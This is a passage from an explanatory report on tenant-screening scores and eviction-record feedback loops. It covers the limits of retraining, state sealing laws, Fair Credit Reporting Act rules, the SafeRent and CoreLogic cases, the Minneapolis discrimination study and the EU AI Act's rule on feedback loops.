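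The guarantee depends on τ, which the lender has to estimate from knowledge of the field before seeing any reactions. The method also needs the true outcome for everyone in the sample, including people the model didn't approve. Because the method doesn't change the model, it can't correct a bad ranking of applicants. If the model is poor enough, the method may keep sending every application to a reviewer.

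### Applying the remedies to tenant screening

Most of these practices run into the same problem in tenant screening, because landlords often have no outcomes for the people they refuse.

| Practice | Obstacle in tenant screening |
|---|---|
| Keep old data | Landlords could refuse people with filings before vendors had models, so old data can have the same gap |
| Penalize or freeze updates | A new filing still changes a tenant's score |
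| Discard flagged cases | This removes the few low-scoring tenants whom landlords accepted |
| Weight by the chance of acceptance | If landlords refuse everyone in a group, there are no outcomes to weight |
| Have some landlords decide without scores | They can still look up court records and refuse the same people |
| Loosen a cutoff gradually | The method counts bad tenants accepted but not good tenants refused |
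| Audit labels | An audit can correct the record of a past tenancy but can't supply one that never happened |

Accepting some applicants at random fills the gap in the data, and the known acceptance probabilities make reweighting possible. But by the earlier estimate, accepting someone with an eviction record at random costs the landlord about $380 in expected losses, while much of the benefit goes to applicants whom a better model would stop rejecting. A landlord with a waiting list gains little from learning that a refused applicant would have paid, because someone else takes the apartment. If landlords put only their own costs into the holdout formula, they would choose a much smaller holdout group than would be best for everybody, and perhaps none at all.

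Random refusal is cheaper for landlords but harms applicants. Someone who would normally qualify has to apply elsewhere, typically for a fee of about $50, and may end up in a worse home. Nobody learns how the refused tenancy would have gone. Random refusal could show only how refusal affects people with good scores, whom landlords rarely turn down.

Retraining would not correct a wrong court record, even with complete data and a model that had stopped changing. The earlier estimate from TransUnion's figures was that landlords evict 14 percent of tenants with an earlier eviction and 3.3 percent of the others. Suppose 20 of every 100 tenants with an eviction on file were matched to someone else's record. Those 20 then have a risk of 3.3 percent, and the other 80 have a risk of about 16.7 percent. A model retrained on all 100 forecasts 14 percent for each. That forecast is right on average,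 so further retraining won't change it, but it is about four times the risk of the 20 misidentified tenants.

The model can't separate the two groups if their records look the same. A person could often tell them apart by comparing each record with the court file, if the file contains a birth date or another identifier. RealPage's figure for a manual check is $7. With about 62 eviction records per 1,000 applicants, as in the earlier estimate for tenants, checking every record would cost $434, or 43 cents per applicant. That would clear many of the misidentified tenants, but it wouldn't help Dana, whose three filings for late rent are real.

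## What do record sealing, lawsuits and regulation correct?

US law can interrupt the loop when a court creates an eviction record, when companies copy or buy it, when a vendor attaches it to an applicant, and when a landlord acts on it.

| Point in the loop | Example of a rule | What the rule leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | California hides new eviction cases for 60 days | Cases that the landlord wins |
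| Sale | Connecticut bans the sale of cases it has taken offline | Copies that companies made earlier |
| Accuracy | Federal law requires vendors to use reasonable procedures | Records that are true but misleading, like Dana's |
| Use | Minnesota bans refusals over cases that ended without an order to leave | Refusals for which the landlord gives another reason |

Almost no rules cover a fifth point, the retraining of the vendor's model. Benfer surveys federal, state and local law and describes no rule that governs retraining. Federal regulators don't review the scoring models either.

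### Sealing at filing, at dismissal or after some years

By September 2025, 20 states and Washington, DC, had adopted laws that seal some eviction records. The laws differ mainly in what triggers the sealing.

| Trigger | Place | When the court hides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | California | At once, but it opens the case if the landlord wins |
| Filing | Colorado | While the case is pending, and afterward if both sides agree |
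| Dismissal or a win for the tenant | Arizona | When the case ends |
| Dismissal or a win for the tenant | Maryland | Within 60 days of the end, if the landlord didn't win possession |
| Dismissal | Utah | At least 120 days after filing, or sooner if both sides agree |
| Dismissal plus elapsed time | Idaho | Three years after filing |
| Elapsed time | Washington, DC | Three years after the case ends, even if the landlord won |
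| Elapsed time | Oregon | Five years after an order to leave, under certain conditions |

The event that triggers sealing matters because courts can't recall copies that companies have already made. In Illinois, one company's database still held almost all the cases that courts sealed retroactively, but almost none of those they sealed at filing. If Maria's first landlord had sued her in Utah and then dropped the case, it could have stayed public for four months, giving a broker that copied the court's files monthly about four chances to collect it. Benfer points out that even the 30-to-60-day waiting periods that several places use give companies time to copy a case.

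The share of cases a dismissal law covers depends on how courts record outcomes. In the Pennsylvania data described earlier, 91 percent of cases ended in a judgment for the landlord, so such a law could hide at most 9 percent of them. In Philadelphia, where more than half of cases ended in a withdrawal or an agreement, it might hide far more.

Laws that clear eviction records after a set time can also help tenants who lost their cases, but they may be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Minnesota required its courts to erase eviction cases after three years. In February 2026 the state's Court of Appeals struck down that provision because it took away judges' control over their own records. The ruling did not affect a separate provision for dismissed cases. Other states' automatic laws could face the same objection, though their constitutions and courts differ.

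Many states seal a record only if the tenant asks, and often only if a judge then agrees. Tenants rarely ask without legal help, so the sealed records may belong to tenants who found a lawyer rather than to those with the most misleading records.

Sealing also changes the data a vendor's model learns from. If a state hides dismissed cases, most of the cases still visible are ones the landlord won, so an eviction record will look like a stronger sign of trouble than before.

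### Public records that vendors can't report

Some places leave the file open but limit its commercial use, as New York does with the bans on selling court data described earlier. Maine keeps certain eviction records only at the courthouse, which makes them slower and more expensive to collect.

Washington State goes further by letting a judge order "limited dissemination" of a case, for example because the landlord had no legal basis for suing. The file stays public, but a screening company may not mention the case in a report or use it as a factor in a score or recommendation. The ban covers old copies as well as new ones, so it avoids the main weakness of retroactive sealing. It is less clear whether a vendor could still use the case as a label when training a model that scores other people.

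### Accuracy, disputes and the seven-year limit

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the main federal law on the content of screening reports, requires vendors to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy." In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $3 million penalty on RealPage for searches that returned records of people with similar surnames. In 2023 a federal court ordered TransUnion's screening business to pay $11 million. The court also required procedures to stop the company from listing a case twice, misreporting its outcome or including sealed records.

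The act also gives applicants a way to correct mistakes. A landlord who rejects someone because of a report must say so and name the company that produced it. The applicant can then dispute an entry, and the company has 30 days to investigate and to correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. By then the landlord has probably rented the apartment to someone else. Many applicants may never dispute an entry, since few of the tenants in TechEquity's surveys knew which company had screened them.

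A third rule generally bars vendors from reporting a civil lawsuit or judgment after seven years, or after the legal deadline for suing over the debt if that is later. Maria's dropped case is three years old, so it could appear on her reports for at least another four years.

These rules would help Randy Dillard Jr. if a vendor had matched him to his father's case, but they do little for Dana, whose three filings are real, recent and correctly matched. The act doesn't require a vendor to show that a filing predicts missed rent, or that landlords are equally likely to file against tenants who behave alike.

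Federal guidance on the act has weakened. In 2021 the CFPB advised that matching records by name alone does not meet the accuracy standard. In January 2024 it added that vendors need procedures to include eviction case outcomes and leave out duplicates and sealed records. The bureau withdrew both opinions in May 2025. The act didn't change, and courts can still consider the bureau's reasoning, but tenants can no longer cite the opinions as current federal policy. The administration also tried to cut the bureau's staff by about 90 percent, which led to several lawsuits. Tenants can still sue vendors, and the FTC can enforce the act.

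### Knowing the reason and testing it

A tenant who gets a clear explanation may still be unable to challenge a score. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why she was refused, but she can't check the score or find out whether a different record would have changed it.

Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries, covering housing, jobs, credit and other fields. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they got at least some evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they got none. The gap probably overstates the value of evidence, because strong cases are more likely to reach the stage where a court orders a company to disclose it. The group without evidence is also small, and one person did all the coding.

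The proposed remedy is a right to resubmit an application with changed facts and see whether the result changes. Maria could ask for her score with and without the dropped filing. If it rose from 560 to 640 without the filing, she would know that the filing had put her below a cutoff of 620. To judge whether the vendor was right to give the filing so much weight, someone would also need to know how similar tenants had fared, including those whom landlords refused.

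### What the SafeRent settlement changed

Lawsuits can also target the score itself. In May 2022 Mary Louis and others sued SafeRent Solutions in Massachusetts under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Courts have read the act to cover disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others without enough justification, even unintentionally.

According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, SafeRent gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants who had housing vouchers. The plaintiffs blamed this partly on the use of credit history, including debts unrelated to renting. They also said the score didn't account for the voucher, although public housing authorities pay an average of more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. If they were right,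 the score partly measured a risk that the landlord didn't face.

SafeRent argued that it wasn't subject to the act because it didn't decide who got an apartment. In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead, partly because the plaintiffs had alleged that landlords relied on the score alone. The parties then settled for $2.275 million, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the deal in its *Final Approval Order* (2024). SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether its scores were discriminatory or inaccurate.

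The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) set aside up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The rest went to applicants and administrative costs. For five years, it also changes how SafeRent can use its scores:

- Landlords who use its "affordable" model get no score and no recommendation to accept or decline.
- Landlords who use its "market" or "no-credit" model get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher.
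- SafeRent can bring back a score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization acceptable to both sides, finds it valid for them.

Removing the score could make a difference, since landlords in So's experiment were harsher on applicants with judgments when they saw a risk score. But SafeRent can still send landlords the underlying records and an ordinary credit score from another company, so a landlord could reject a voucher holder over the same credit history that the plaintiffs objected to.

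The agreement doesn't say how an organization should test a new score. If the organization used only the payment records of tenants whom landlords had accepted, it would face the selective labels problem, and a score that wrongly excluded many good tenants could pass.

### Why CoreLogic won

A Connecticut case against the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, ended differently. It concerned criminal records, but the legal question also matters for eviction records.

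In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment with her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury from an accident. The building's manager, WinnResidential, rejected him because CoreLogic's screening product reported a criminal record. The local staff saw only that a record existed. Months later Arroyo learned that the record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania that had not led to a conviction. The authorities there then withdrew the charge. Mikhail was allowed to move in 14 months after the refusal.

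Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. In July 2023, after a ten-day trial, a Connecticut judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act didn't cover the company's role, but found that CoreLogic had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by preventing Arroyo from getting her son's file for several months. Six days after that ruling, the Massachusetts judge let the claims against SafeRent proceed.

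In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic on all the claims before it. The court held that the center had no right to sue, because spending money to oppose a company's practices doesn't count as an injury. It also reversed the credit reporting decision because the copy of Arroyo's guardianship document lacked a visible court seal.

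On housing discrimination, the court disagreed with part of the trial judge's reasoning and held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't exempt screening companies as a class. But it also held that a plaintiff must show a direct link between the company's conduct and the refusal, which Arroyo hadn't done. WinnResidential had chosen which offenses counted and how many years back to look, and it made the final decision.

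The two cases suggest that a vendor is legally safer if the landlord sets the rules. A vendor that designs a score and turns it into a recommendation has a weaker claim that the landlord made the choice. But the distinction isn't clear-cut, because SafeRent's recommendations also depended on cutoffs that landlords chose.

The requirement of a direct link is an even greater obstacle for someone harmed by the later steps of a feedback loop. The Second Circuit cited Supreme Court rulings that generally limit liability to the first step after the unlawful conduct. A refusal might meet that test, but a second eviction two years after the refusal pushed a tenant into a more expensive apartment almost certainly wouldn't.

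Tenants may also get less federal help with such cases. The government supported the plaintiffs in the SafeRent case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urged the Second Circuit to overturn the trial judge's decision for CoreLogic. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact.

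### The case for letting landlords see records

Landlords have a legitimate interest in knowing whether an applicant is likely to pay. An eviction can cost them several months' rent, and an owner with one apartment can't spread that loss across other tenants. The public also has an interest in open courts. If eviction files are secret, reporters and researchers can't easily find out which landlords sue most often or whether judges treat tenants fairly. Massachusetts partly solves this by allowing sealed data to be released without names for research and journalism.

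The average cost to landlords of hiding eviction records looks small. By the earlier estimates, about 62 of every 1,000 tenants have a past eviction, and each of these tenants costs the landlord about $380 more than other tenants do. A landlord who had refused all such tenants and began accepting them in that proportion would expect to lose about $24 more per tenant, or half a day's rent at $1,500 a month. The true figure could be higher, because the estimates come from tenants whom landlords had accepted despite their records.

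Landlords who can't tell which applicants have clean records might ask everyone for a larger deposit. Tenants with clean records would then have to pay more, and those without savings could lose the apartment. An extra $24 in expected losses wouldn't justify a much larger deposit, but landlords may fear greater losses.

A more serious worry is that landlords will use an applicant's race to guess whether they have a record. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it is illegal. Suppose 10 percent of applicants in one group and 20 percent in another have an earlier eviction. If the eviction rate is 14 percent for those with a record and 3.3 percent for the rest, the groups' average rates would be 4.4 and 5.4 percent. At $3,500 per eviction, the groups' expected costs would differ by about $37 per tenant. A landlord who treated the two groups very differently would therefore be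 relying on much more than the missing eviction records.

### What happened in Minneapolis

In *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, Gorzig and Rho (2025) tested whether restricting tenant screening leads landlords to discriminate more. From June 2020, Minneapolis barred landlords with more than 15 units from considering evictions at least three years old, many older convictions, or an applicant's credit score. These landlords could also no longer require an income of three times the rent or a deposit of more than one month's rent. Neighboring St. Paul introduced nearly identical rules in March 2021.

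Between January 2020 and February 2021, the researchers sent emails from invented applicants to landlords who advertised online. A computer program randomly assigned the applicants names that people associate with white, African American or Somali American men or women. The researchers recorded whether the landlord replied positively, for instance by offering to show the apartment. The study covered more than 6,700 listings, according to *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening* (McKay and Leo, 2023).

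After the rules took effect, the gap in positive replies between applicants with white names and each of the other two groups, those with Black names and those with Somali names, grew by more than 15 percentage points in Minneapolis. It grew most for men, for homes with at least two bedrooms, and in areas with more reported crime. For the larger homes, positive replies to Black and Somali names fell while those to white names rose.

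The researchers then compared the change in Minneapolis with the change in St. Paul. As a made-up example, if the gap rose from 5 to 21 points in Minneapolis and from 5 to 8 in St. Paul, the estimated effect of the rules would be 16 − 3 = 13 points. This comparison removes the effects of anything that changed the gap equally in both cities, such as the pandemic.

The comparison doesn't account for events that affected Minneapolis more. A police officer murdered George Floyd there in May 2020, a week before the rules began, and large protests followed. Gorzig and Rho got similar results when they left out south Minneapolis, where most of the property damage occurred, so damage to buildings is an unlikely explanation. But the murder and protests could have changed landlords' attitudes throughout the city.

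The rules also covered only landlords with more than 15 units at first, while the gap grew most in larger homes, which are more often single-family houses. Some of their owners may not yet have been covered, which makes the result harder to attribute to the rules. The rules could still have affected these owners if they misunderstood the law or changed their behavior early.

The study is still a strong warning about restrictions of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about sealing eviction records, because Minneapolis restricted several kinds of information at once and landlords could still look up old cases. It also measured only the first reply to an email. Black applicants without any record got fewer replies under the new rules, but applicants with old evictions might have been more likely to get an apartment. Researchers would have to measure both effects to weigh the benefit against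 the harm.

### How far the hiring evidence carries over

"Ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on a first application, raise similar concerns. Gorzig and Rho describe an experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, who sent invented job applications before and after such laws took effect. The gap in employers' responses to young white and Black men grew from 7 to 43 percent. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen also found that the laws hurt young Black men, though later work found that this result depended on the statistical model. Other studies found little effect, or better chances of public-sector jobs for people with records.

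Hiring is an imperfect comparison for housing. An employer usually wants the best candidate, while a landlord may accept anyone who seems likely to pay and look after the apartment. Employers also spend less time on applications from minority groups, whereas landlords spend more. A landlord who couldn't see an eviction record might therefore look for other evidence, such as a reference, instead of relying on race. The Minneapolis results suggest that many landlords didn't do this, at least when deciding whether to answer an email.

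Sealing also differs from ban the box, under which an employer can usually still check the record later. Expungement, which removes a criminal record, is a closer comparison. It improved employment for people with records, especially Black people. But that finding is about people whose records were removed, so it doesn't show whether employers became more suspicious of others, the harm that Gorzig and Rho found.

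### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must deal with any such loops that occur.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name private tenant screening, but it includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, and the act's preamble mentions access to housing as one reason. A tenant score based largely on credit history might therefore count as high-risk, while a simple search for eviction cases probably wouldn't. The act doesn't apply to a US vendor that screens only US tenants for US landlords.

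The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses on this list until December 2, 2027, at the latest, so the date depends on that amendment.

Even if the act covered a vendor, Article 15's rule on feedback loops wouldn't apply to a fixed model, because the rule covers only systems that continue to learn. Feedback that doesn't depend on retraining would continue.
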